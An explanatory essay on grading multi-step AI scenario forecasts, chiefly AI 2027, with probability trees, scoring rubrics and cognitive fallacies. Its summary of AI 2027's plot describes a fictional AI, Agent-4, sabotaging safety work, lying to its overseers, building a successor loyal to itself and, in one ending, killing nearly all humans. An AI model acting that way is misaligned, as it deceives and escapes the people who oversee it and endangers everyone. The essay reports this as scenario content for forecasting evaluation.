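# How to evaluate multi-step AI scenario forecasts when early steps turn out differently

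## What a multi-step AI scenario claims

A scenario forecast is a prediction written as a dated story. Scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI) usually start with the systems that exist at the time of writing and end with systems far more capable than people, and their later steps depend on earlier ones. To write one, a forecaster must explain how each development would lead to the next, which isn't necessary when giving only a probability for "human-level AI by 2030". Scenarios are also hard to evaluate, because an early mistake changes the circumstances of every later step.

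Readers who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a scenario has failed, because they assume different things about what it claimed. For example, a scenario might have four steps: AI agents become useful programmers, they speed up the research that produces better AI, a rival country steals the leading company's best model, and the company, with the rival now close behind, keeps using an AI that its own safety staff distrust. Suppose the first two steps happen, but the date for the theft passes without one. One reader concludes that the scenario has failed, since the theft was supposed to put the company under pressure. Another replies that the fourth step hasn't been tested, because nobody has seen how the company behaves with a rival close behind. A third expects the theft and the step after it to happen a year late.

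### Forecasts, explorations and recommendations

The four steps are a compressed version of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that several people have since graded. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) write, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," and add that the scenario is not a recommendation. They can therefore be judged as forecasters, which means that most of what they called likely should happen, and roughly when they said it would.

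Other writers use the same narrative form without taking on that standard. In an exploratory scenario, the author writes one of several stories for testing plans and does not claim that it is likely. *The future of AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, contains five such stories. They differ mainly in whether automated research makes AI progress fast or progress stays gradual, and in whether one developer dominates or many compete. Each story lists its assumptions and then splits into two endings. In "Plateau", AI companies run short of good training data, and the leading firm bets its future on one last, enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints and investors flee. In the other, it succeeds, a competitor releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

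The two endings cannot both come true, so counting misses would be pointless. The way the Centre for Future Generations built the set is another reason not to count them. It started with 25 factors, cut them to nine, and treated each as something that either happens or does not, which gives 512 combinations. The team threw out those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest. It left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, in its own words "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policymakers. The share of stories that contain misuse is therefore not an estimate of how likely misuse is. Readers can fairly ask whether the assumptions fit together, whether the stories cover the futures that matter for the decision, and whether a policy that holds up in all of them is really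 more robust.

A third kind of scenario recommends a course of action. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) described as a prescription. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) until 2040. If governments ignore the plan, no prediction has failed, so a critic should ask whether they could follow it and whether it would work if they did.

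These categories fit individual claims better than whole documents. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, but it includes a forecast that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the intervention. One of the Centre for Future Generations' takeaways is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", which events can also prove wrong.

### How the authors wrote *AI 2027*

The scenario has five named authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, directs the AI Futures Project. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded an AI policy advocacy group, and Romeo Dean worked on the chip and security forecasts. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

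AI 2027 was written one period at a time. Its authors began with the months up to mid-2025 and repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. Feedback from over 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the development of advanced AI, also shaped the scenario. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, an exercise takes four hours and 8 to 14 people, and it opens in April 2027 of the story, the last moment that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". From that common start, some groups ended with an AI that followed human intentions and some with one that did not. Taiwan was sometimes invaded, and a few games escalated to world war. The published story after April 2027 is thus one of many paths that the authors had watched people produce.

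Alongside the narrative, they published supplementary forecasts on computing power, timelines, the speed of the final takeoff, AI goals and security. Lifland explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, that the story took its computing numbers and the AI's goals from the supplements. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and mostly explained the authors' reasoning, because moving the story by a year would have required a great deal of rewriting. An error in the timelines model therefore does not automatically carry over to the narrative, or vice versa.

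### What happens in it

The plot depends on AI R&D uplift, which is how many times faster AI research or coding goes with AI's help. An uplift of 1.5 means a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, and they apply the uplift figure only to progress in algorithms. The main actor is OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads in AI.

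| Date in the story | Main step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents appear; they impress in demonstrations and bungle ordinary tasks |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds record-sized datacentres and aims its models at AI research |
| Early 2026 | Uplift at OpenBrain reaches 1.5 |
| Mid-2026 | China starts to merge its AI companies' research into one national effort |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs, and junior programmers struggle to find work |
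| January 2027 | A new model, Agent-2, brings uplift to 3 |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than the best human engineers, faster and cheaply; uplift is 4 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses every human AI researcher; uplift is about 50; staff find signs that it is sabotaging safety work |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower tells the press, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4 |

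The story splits at the vote. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, superintelligence arrives by December 2027, and robot factories spread across the world. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. Researchers prove that Agent-4 has been lying, shut it down, and build more transparent models. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and obeys its overseers, a small group of executives and officials who hold immense power.

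The authors wrote the race ending by following what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they instead assumed that humans stay in control and looked for the most likely way to get there. Lifland told AXRP that they tried for some time to write a version in which solving the safety problem takes longer than a two- or three-month pause, but could not make one seem realistic. So the slowdown ending is not a prediction that a vote to slow down would usually turn out well.

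### The scenario as a tree

This tree shows five of the steps. The probabilities are invented for illustration because the authors did not publish a comparable set.

```
Uplift reaches 1.5 (early 2026)
|-- no  (0.2): no story
`-- yes (0.8): China steals the leading model (Feb 2027)?
    |-- no  (0.5): no story
    `-- yes (0.5): AI out-codes the best humans (Mar 2027)?
        |-- no  (0.4): no story
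        `-- yes (0.6): staff catch the AI deceiving them (Sep 2027)?
            |-- no  (0.5): no story
            `-- yes (0.5): the committee votes (Oct 2027)
                |-- continue  (0.6): race ending
                `-- slow down (0.4): slowdown ending
```

A *step* is one claim that someone can check against events, such as the theft. A *branch* is one of the ways a step can turn out, together with what follows from it. The *condition* of a branch is whatever has to happen before the branch can occur. For example, the vote happens only if the deception is discovered. To *resolve* a step is to settle it as yes, no or a value once the facts are known. Some steps are easy to resolve. *AI 2027* forecast that agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and anyone can look up the actual score. An uplift of 1.5 is much harder to resolve, because someone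 has to estimate how fast the research would have gone without AI.

Each number in the tree is a conditional probability, the chance of that outcome given everything above it. Multiplying them along a route gives the *path probability*, the chance that every step on the route happens:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.072

The race path has a probability of about 7% and the slowdown path about 5%. In the remaining 88% of cases, events take one of the branches marked "no story". Each step on the race path had at least an even chance, but the path as a whole is unlikely because each added detail lowers its probability. A low path probability is therefore very weak evidence about whether the forecaster judged each step well.

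The tree also puts the steps in a single line, even though some steps don't depend on the one before. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain develops its superhuman coder from its own research, so the coder would be about as likely if China never stole the model. The likelihood of the vote would change a good deal, because the argument for continuing depends on a Chinese project being only two months behind. The first reader in the opening example was thinking of the vote and would have been wrong about the coder.

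Lifland and his co-authors aimed to state what they thought most likely on the main points, and filled in details they knew to be improbable. Lifland recalled giving the particular goals they assigned to the AI a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He explained to AXRP why they did not pick the most likely branch at every step. If some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome for any given month is that it does not happen. Over three years, though, the chance of at least one such event is about two in three, and a story assembled from the most likely months contains none.

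### Most likely date and median date

The year in the title has caused more confusion than any event in the scenario. A forecaster who is unsure when something will happen spreads probability over many years. The spread is usually lopsided, because the event can't happen in the past but could happen much later than expected. Here is an invented example of such a forecast, as it might have looked in early 2025.

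| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 12% | 12% |
| 2027 | 24% | 36% |
| 2028 | 18% | 54% |
| 2029 | 12% | 66% |
| 2030 | 8% | 74% |
| 2031–2035 | 14% | 88% |
| Later or never | 12% | 100% |

The *modal* date is the single most likely one, here 2027. The *median* is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, which here falls in 2028. Although 2027 is the most likely year, this forecaster gives a 64% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of that year.

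The AI 2027 scenario moves faster than its authors' median forecasts. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the Astral Codex Ten post announcing the scenario, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. Other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events move faster than in about four out of five possible futures. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario's home page explaining that 2027 had been their modal year. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complains that several newspapers compared the project's old modal date with its new median dates, which makes the change in its forecasts look larger than it was.

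### What an evaluator may be grading

Disputes about whether a scenario "came true" often mix four different grades.

The dates are the easiest claims to check but, late in the scenario, the least informative. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their forecast is much better grounded through 2026 than afterward, because until then it mostly extends existing trends in computing power and test scores. During 2027, their AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. They consider it plausible that this happens up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. A six-month miss on a 2026 step therefore counts against their forecast far more than the same miss on a step from autumn 2027.

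A scenario can be right about events but wrong about their dates. A theft in 2028 would still be the theft the scenario describes. The grader has to separate main points from incidental details. The growing role of government is a main point, while the committee's 6–4 margin is included because a story needs some number.

A forecaster can also get events right for the wrong reasons, so the causal links need a separate grade. Suppose AI progress doubles in speed during 2027 because companies bought twice as many chips. The acceleration in *AI 2027* would have happened, but the explanation for it, AI doing the research, would have been wrong. Conversely, a causal link can hold even if an earlier event in the scenario doesn't happen. A Chinese company might catch up through its own work rather than theft, and an American company might then ignore safety warnings for fear of losing. That would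 support the link between a close race and cutting corners.

The remaining grade is for usefulness, which is most of what can be graded in an exploratory scenario. Lifland says the concrete story in *AI 2027* was meant to give critics something definite to dispute, help people who agree with it set priorities, and reach readers whom an abstract argument would not. A story can do all of that and still be wrong, and whether working with scenarios leads to better decisions is a separate empirical question. For *AI 2027*, a good grade for usefulness cannot make up for a bad one for accuracy, because its authors wrote that they were "sticking our necks out with concrete predictions" so that people could judge years later who had been right.

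## Turning a scenario into steps that can be graded

*AI 2027* makes concrete predictions in the form of a story, so an evaluator first has to decide which sentences count as claims, what would make each one true, and by when. The evaluator then puts the claims in a table, one per row. Each row gives the original wording, the question to settle, a deadline, the source that will settle it, the earlier claims it depends on, and a rating of how hard it was to predict. Ideally the evaluator fills in all of this before checking what happened, and then at least one other person grades the same rows.

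### Building the list

The first job is to collect every claim, including the ones that look bad. The blogger Dan Luu graded the records of well-known futurists and found that almost all of them made many predictions and later counted only the successes. Someone who gets 20 of 500 predictions right is 4% accurate, but can still fill a page with successes. It also helps to read the whole document before grading any part of it. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Jonny Spicer (2025) graded an essay that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 and missed a claim about 2022 because it was in the section on 2024.

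Some sentences shouldn't be on the list because nothing could make them wrong. Arb Research, a consultancy that graded predictions by three science fiction writers, marked one passage "unambiguously right" although, as Luu points out, it only asked questions about how computers might affect professional sports. Other sentences can be wrong but were already true when the author wrote them. *AI 2027* describes in several paragraphs how companies train language models, and the AI Futures Project admits in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that this was an easy prediction because it was already true. An evaluator can drop such claims or give them the lowest difficulty mark, but should follow the same rule for every scenario in a comparison.

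Next, the evaluator splits compound claims. One sentence in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay makes four claims about the biggest models of 2023: they have about half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, take a year to train, and use a significant share of Nvidia's chips. Each claim needs its own row, because a single grade for all four could mark three correct claims wrong because of one error, or overlook the error because the other three were correct.

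The predicted cause of an event also needs its own row. In the 2021 essay, Kokotajlo predicted that AI agents that can browse the web and use a computer would arrive in 2025, after companies trained language models to play games such as Diplomacy. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that the agents did arrive, but that companies had trained them on maths, coding and web research problems instead. With separate rows, he gets a hit for the agents and a miss for the training method, which fairly describes what he knew.

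Without an agreed deadline and source, people can grade the same step differently. *AI 2027* forecast that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, in mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) compared this with a score of 82% from late September and called the forecast remarkably close. But that score came from letting the model try each problem several times in parallel and picking the best attempt, and a reader objected that nobody knew how many attempts it took or whether a human would have been cheaper. The AI Futures Project used 74.5% when it graded itself, so the forecast missed by 3 points or by more than 10, depending on which score is used.

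The OSWorld forecast had a different problem, because a corrected version of the test had replaced the one the forecast used. OpenAI's Operator agent scored 38% on the old version and 31% on the new one. Readers of *Checking in on AI-2027* also disagreed about whether "August" meant the start or the end of the month. Specifying "the highest single-attempt score on the official leaderboard on 31 August 2025" and naming a substitute in case the test changed would have prevented most of this ambiguity.

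Fictional actors also need to be matched to real ones. OpenBrain is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in the story, while the AI Futures Project estimated the real lead among American companies at 0 to 2 months. With no clear leader, a grader who decides afterwards which company counts as OpenBrain can pick a different one for each claim. The project compared OpenBrain's revenue with OpenAI's, which is reasonable, but an outside grader should set a rule beforehand for choosing the company, such as "the AI developer with the highest revenue".

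The dependencies column records the tree from the previous section. In the 2021 essay, AI propaganda spreads widely in 2024, and by 2026 political groups have retreated to entirely separate online platforms. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically missed on the propaganda. The essay treats the separate platforms as a result of what AI does to the internet, so if the platforms prediction also fails, the two misses are partly one error counted twice. The table has to show this link so that graders can decide how much the second miss should count, which the next section covers.

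### Marking difficulty

A correct forecast deserves more credit when the outcome was harder to predict. Spicer used two scales from Arb Research, one for correctness and one for difficulty.

| Mark | Correctness | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unambiguously wrong | |
| 1 | Ambiguous or a near miss | Most people knew it already |
| 2 | Unambiguously right | Most experts expected it |
| 3 | | A guess, but in line with an existing trend |
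| 4 | | Ahead of the trend, or unusually specific |
| 5 | | Real foresight, since no trend pointed that way |

Multiplying the two gives a score from 0 to 10, which Arb calls "smartness". A correct claim scores 2 if everyone already believed it and 10 if nobody expected it.

The formula gives a wrong claim zero points however confident the author was, so a scenario full of unlikely claims can outscore a careful one. For example, a claim of difficulty 5 with a 40% chance of coming true has an expected score of 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, twice the score of an obvious claim that is certain to come true. The natural remedy would be to penalise misplaced confidence, but that requires probabilities, which most scenarios don't give for their claims.

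Hindsight can also distort the difficulty mark, since a correct guess looks more prescient once everyone knows it was correct. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov, 2023) explains how forecasting tournaments avoid relying on one person's impression. They adjust scores for the difficulty of each question, in the simplest case by measuring how far a forecaster's score lies from the average on that question. Scenario claims rarely have enough rival forecasts for this, but even one comparison is useful. In a survey that the AI Futures Project cites, forecasters predicted a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81%. *AI 2027* was too optimistic about the test, but so were other people. The revenue forecast deserves a higher difficulty mark, because the survey's respondents guessed about half of the AI companies' actual total, whereas the scenario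 gave its leading company $18 billion and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

### One vague sentence, three questions

*AI 2027* says that by late 2025 "finishes training" has become a misnomer, because "models are frequently updated to newer versions trained on additional data". A reader of the authors' self-assessment gave this prediction a B or B-minus and complained that "frequently" was never defined. He had taken it to mean that companies would retrain a model every day or week on the latest text from the internet, while *AI 2027* meant something closer to regular new releases.

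An evaluator could turn the sentence into these questions, using OpenAI as the real counterpart of OpenBrain:

| Question | Source | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI release at least three new versions of its main ChatGPT model between 1 July and 31 December 2025? | OpenAI's release notes | Nothing earlier |
| Will at least two of those versions be further training of the same base model? | OpenAI's technical reports, up to 31 March 2026 | The first question resolving yes |
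| Will OpenAI say that it retrains its main model on new text at least once a week? | OpenAI's announcements | A working method for continual learning |

The first question is easy to resolve, but the number three isn't in the scenario. The evaluator has to choose it, and if they do so after the releases are known, two or five might seem just as natural. It is best to agree on the threshold with the author, or at least publish it early.

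The second question matches the sentence most closely but may never be answered. In its grading, the AI Futures Project judged that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably continuations of one base model, and noted that outsiders generally guess this but OpenAI has not confirmed it. Under the rule in the table, the claim stays unresolved. This probably denies the forecast credit for a correct claim, but giving credit now would mean relying on a rumour.

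The third question follows the reader's interpretation and has the wrong date. The AI Futures Project replied in the comments that in the story, continual learning happens in early 2027, so the 2025 passage isn't a prediction of it. The question belongs in the table with a 2027 deadline.

Rephrasing a scenario step as a question doesn't make it gradable unless the question also specifies what evidence will settle it. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a page on a prediction market site, lets people bet on whether the "mainstream narrative" about AI has shifted from expecting the hype to blow over to accepting AI as "the next big thing". Traders at one point gave this a 62% chance. Because the question wasn't tied to a named poll or a count of newspaper articles, they were partly betting on the personal judgment of whoever resolves it.

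### How Kokotajlo's 2021 essay did

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Like *AI 2027*, it describes a possible future one period at a time. Spicer extracted 35 claims from the sections on 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Claims | Fully correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Average correctness (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
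| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| All | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

Spicer's summary line lists 8 claims as partly correct and 6 as wrong, which doesn't match the yearly rows. It also gives an average correctness of 1.43, but the rows give 1.34. These errors don't change the overall result that more than half the claims were fully right. The published average for smartness is 3.37 out of 10, and the claims that impressed Spicer most were specific, such as the amount of computing power in the largest training run of 2024.

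Accuracy fell from year to year, as one would expect. Kokotajlo wrote each year as a continuation of his guess about the year before, so early errors carried forward, and later years left more time for events he hadn't thought of. Luu cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance about five years out.

But distance may not explain the whole decline. Spicer had the impression that technical claims did better than claims about society, and the year with the most claims also had some of the worst misses outside pure AI research, including the prediction that "lots of new fabs" would end the chip shortage. The samples are also tiny. If one of the fully correct claims for 2023 had been wrong, that year's share of fully correct claims would have fallen from 50% to 40%, below the 44% for 2024.

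Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. He changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who did not review every claim and later wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Others have since disagreed with individual verdicts. Spicer counted the forecast that the hype would begin to fade in 2024 among the clearest misses, but one reader thought it was exactly right. He listed the forecast that no substantially bigger models would appear in 2024 among the most impressive, but Collier counted it as wrong because companies did train some bigger models. The word "substantially" is vague enough to support either verdict. Two people grading separately and comparing notes would have found these cases before publication, and could have reported how often they disagreed.

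Spicer also compared the essay with Isaac Asimov's predictions, which averaged 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness in Arb's report. The comparison is weak, as he partly acknowledges. Asimov looked 36 years ahead on average, and Kokotajlo no more than about three and a half. Different people chose and graded the claims, and a trend that helps someone forecast two years ahead may be useless over several decades. Applying the same scales to other forecasts from 2021 about the same three years would be more informative.

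### What language models can take over

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, so automating it is worth trying. In an early test, Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used language models to extract predictions from a newspaper article by Asimov. GPT-4o extracted anywhere from 6 to 17 claims from the same text, depending on the run, while o1, a newer model, extracted 12 to 17. In a representative run, 10 of the extracted predictions matched ones on Arb's list of 14, and 7 of those 10 got the same score.

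For the 2021 essay, Spicer used o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025, to extract and grade claims. It produced 29 claims, and he considered 23 of them valid, including two he had overlooked. It also merged several predictions into one and missed others, such as the claim that AIs would not cleverly deceive people in 2024. In one case it invented a deadline of 2030 and then resolved the claim anyway, although 2030 was five years away. Its correctness marks differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, probably in part because it could not search the web.

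*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the forecasting company FutureSearch that writes and resolves forecasting questions. AI agents with web access read news articles and company forecasts, drafted 14,073 questions, and added exact criteria. Other agents then rated each question on ambiguity, quality and whether an AI could resolve it. Only questions with top marks on all three were kept, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed.

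To resolve the questions a few months later, the system ran three agents on each one and brought in a different model when the agents disagreed, which happened 131 times. An expert then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four errors. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were well formed and that the system resolves about 95% correctly. The forecasting site Metaculus, where people write the questions, has historically annulled about 8% of them. The system also saves a lot of time, since a human needs an average of 13 minutes per question even with AI help.

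However, it is harder to extract good questions from a scenario than from a stream of news. FutureSearch could discard nine out of ten draft questions and keep the cleanest. Someone grading *AI 2027* can't discard a claim because it is awkward to grade, since it may be central to the plot. The test is therefore better evidence of how well AI can resolve a good question than of how well it can extract one from a story.

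Its agents still had trouble establishing that something did *not* happen when it wouldn't have been widely reported, and the main model tended to take search snippets at face value instead of declaring a question unanswerable. A Chinese theft of model weights could stay secret for years, so finding no reports of one is poor evidence that it didn't happen. A person should review any confident "no" on a claim like this.

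### Choices that move a grade

Two evaluators can grade the same scenario very differently, even with good questions and correct answers. One example is *Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the work of an AI researcher) by 2027, enormous investment, and an arms race between the United States and China. In *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) had Claude check the essay's main claims against evidence from March 2026 and had another model, Gemini, criticise the result.

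Readers objected that the check gave too little weight to the arms race, which they considered central to the essay. One argued that China had not made the kind of push Aschenbrenner expected, so the essay had done worse than its good marks for computing power and investment suggested. Harris added a section on China in response. The first list was accurate, but it had too few rows on the subject that mattered most.

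Three months later, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) graded eight claims: three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. Harris's check had called AI revenue the clearest miss, but the scorecard chose the claim that freely downloadable models would fade. Aschenbrenner was right if that claim means only that the very best models would stay proprietary. But his policy advice depends on secrecy giving America a lasting lead, and downloadable models were only three to six months behind, so the scorecard uses the broader reading. It also states in advance what would reverse the verdict, as any evaluator can: a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

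The same problem arises with quantitative claims. Of the 15 that the AI Futures Project graded, 7 concern computing power. When it averaged over individual claims, progress was 75% as fast as in the scenario. When it averaged over categories, so that computing power counted only once, the figure was about 58% to 66%. The project reasonably prefers the second method, even though it makes the scenario look less accurate, because it considers computing power less informative about the pace of AI than the capabilities themselves.

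Scores depend just as much on how near misses are counted. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous set as hits, partials or misses. Of 69 predictions since 2018, it counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count and 57% if partials get half credit. For the latest ten predictions, with 2 hits and 5 partials, the rates are 20% and 45%. The report grades its own predictions, but it keeps the original wording and publishes a reason for each verdict, so a sceptic can redo the count.

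They can grade a prediction as partial if it gets the event right but the size wrong, or the trend right but the company wrong. A prediction that comes true late gets no partial credit. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. They marked it a miss a year later, and it came true after that.

Others have treated the middle category differently. Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned Arb's report, left ambiguous claims and near misses out of his count, while Luu argues that a near miss is still a miss. The 2021 essay scores 54% if only full hits count, 67% if the middle category gets half credit, and 73% if the middle category is left out.

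Easy claims add a further distortion. Here is an invented set of ten claims, written in 2025 about 2027.

| Claim | Difficulty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots still make factual errors | 1 | Right |
| AI companies publish rules for their models | 1 | Right |
| Spending on AI chips grows | 1 | Right |
| The top score on a coding test passes 90% by June | 3 | Near miss: August |
| The leading company's revenue passes $50 billion | 3 | Right |
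| The largest training run grows tenfold | 3 | Near miss: sixfold |
| AI writes 90% of one company's code | 4 | Near miss: 75% |
| A government buys a stake in the leading company | 4 | Wrong |
| A foreign state steals the leading model | 5 | Wrong |
| AI triples the speed of AI research | 5 | Wrong |

A lenient grader keeps all ten claims and accepts near misses as directionally right, which gives the scenario 7 out of 10, or 70%. A strict grader agrees on every fact but removes the three claims that were safe when the author wrote them and counts near misses as wrong, which gives 1 out of 7, or 14%. Removing the safe claims alone would lower the lenient grade to 57%, and rejecting near misses alone would lower it to 40%. On Arb's scales, the set earns 22 of 60 possible points, or 37%.

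Splitting a step into several claims can also change the grade. If the theft becomes three claims (the theft, the spy who carries it out, and the government's public response), the lenient grade drops to 7 out of 12. With the dependency column, a grader can show all three rows and still count them as one step.

Real gaps are sometimes wider than the one in the invented example. Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for a set of predictions from 2004 when he graded them as written, and 7 or 8 out of 9 when he graded them on whether they were directionally right. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy. Luu checked a list that a supporter had cited as evidence and found that 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate, or 7%, had come true. Anyone comparing two forecasters' percentages therefore needs to see both lists of claims and, if the original graders used different rules,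 to grade both lists again under one set.

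## Deciding how much one failed step should count

After judging each claim, the evaluator has to decide what the wrong ones mean for the rest of the scenario. A miss can be a sign that the author misunderstood how events would unfold, but even excellent forecasters miss regularly. To tell the difference, it helps to know how likely the author thought the step was, how likely other forecasters thought it was, and which later steps depended on it.

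### Why an early miss is normal

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and the author gives each an 80% chance of happening if the one before it has happened. The path probability is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The chance that the first three steps all happen is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the chance that at least one fails is about 49%. Even if the probabilities are right, about half of scenarios like this one will have a failed step among the first three.

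| Chance of each step, given the last | One of the first three fails | All ten happen |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 49% | 11% |
| 90% | 27% | 35% |
| 95% | 14% | 60% |
| 98% | 6% | 82% |

An author would need to be about 98% confident in every step to be 80% confident in the whole path, and that much confidence is rarely reasonable for claims about politics or new technology. We can therefore infer very little about an author from the fact alone that events departed from their long scenario.

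The number of misses is better evidence of a forecaster's accuracy than any single miss, as long as the misses are independent. A well-calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent claims at 80% each should expect two misses, and would get five or more only about 3% of the time. But if five claims fail because they all depended on one event that never happened, they amount to one miss, and the 3% figure doesn't apply.

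Most scenario authors don't publish these probabilities. An evaluator can ask for them before the outcome is known, or try a range of plausible values and see whether the verdict changes. An author may not have been confident in every step. Lifland, for example, expected real AIs to have different goals from those in *AI 2027*.

### Why detail makes a story more convincing

Readers rarely do this multiplication, and detail tends to make a story seem more probable to them. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1983 by describing Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination as a student. About 85% of the people they asked thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman used the term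 *conjunction fallacy* for the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone.

Another of their experiments was closer to scenario writing. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, even though the first question covered a break for any reason, including an invasion. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

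In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe attackers using an insider's credentials to copy the leading American model in 25 pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. These details answer a reasonable objection, that nobody could move such a huge file out of a datacentre unnoticed. They also make the exact event less likely than a theft by some other method. An evaluator should therefore grade "China steals the leading American model" and treat the 25 servers as an illustration.

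Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, goes further and rejects the whole approach. Lunt, a programmer who expects language models to plateau, argues that each link in a giant chain of reasoning adds uncertainty "until the whole thing is worthless". This is a good argument against relying on a scenario's exact sequence of events, but a weaker one against its predicted outcome, which could come about through a different sequence.

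### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying step probabilities can also make a conclusion look much less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him about a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chances at 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. At 50% each, his chance of passing the last two would have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

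Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes that people make in such calculations. They estimate the probability of each stage as it looks today, instead of assuming that every earlier stage has already happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the conclusion. And they prefer moderate probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages.

Even someone who knows the rule can easily make the first mistake. Suppose a forecaster in 2015 thinks there is a 10% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who would pass each of six stages 90% of the time, and a 90% chance that he is a weak one, who would pass each stage 45% of the time. At the start, each stage looks like a coin flip. But after Trump passes four, there is a 64% chance that he is the strong candidate, and his chance of passing the last two is 59%, rather than the 25% that two coin flips would give.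 At the start, his chance of passing all six is about 6%, almost four times what six coin flips would give.

The 2% forecast may still have been reasonable when it was made. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later article on the same case, accepts that a low number may have been justified in August 2015 and places the error in the implied forecast for March, when Trump's success so far should have raised his odds at the remaining stages. One surprising nomination is also weak evidence against forecasting in stages. In the replies to Yudkowsky, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters routinely broke questions into stages. Another reader complained that calling the method a fallacy lets people dismiss an argument because it has several stages, without finding anything wrong with them.

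Moderate probabilities sometimes do little harm. Lunt criticises how the *AI 2027* team estimated the time from an AI that can do all coding to one that can do all AI research. The team considered four cases, with probabilities of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%, in which human researchers would need zero, two, five and five years. Lunt suspects that the percentages are close to 25% only because there are four options. But the cases are alternatives, so the team takes a weighted average of the years instead of multiplying the probabilities together. The average is 3.5 years with the team's percentages and 3 years with 25% for each case. The numbers of years affect the result much more, and Lunt is right that those are guesses too.

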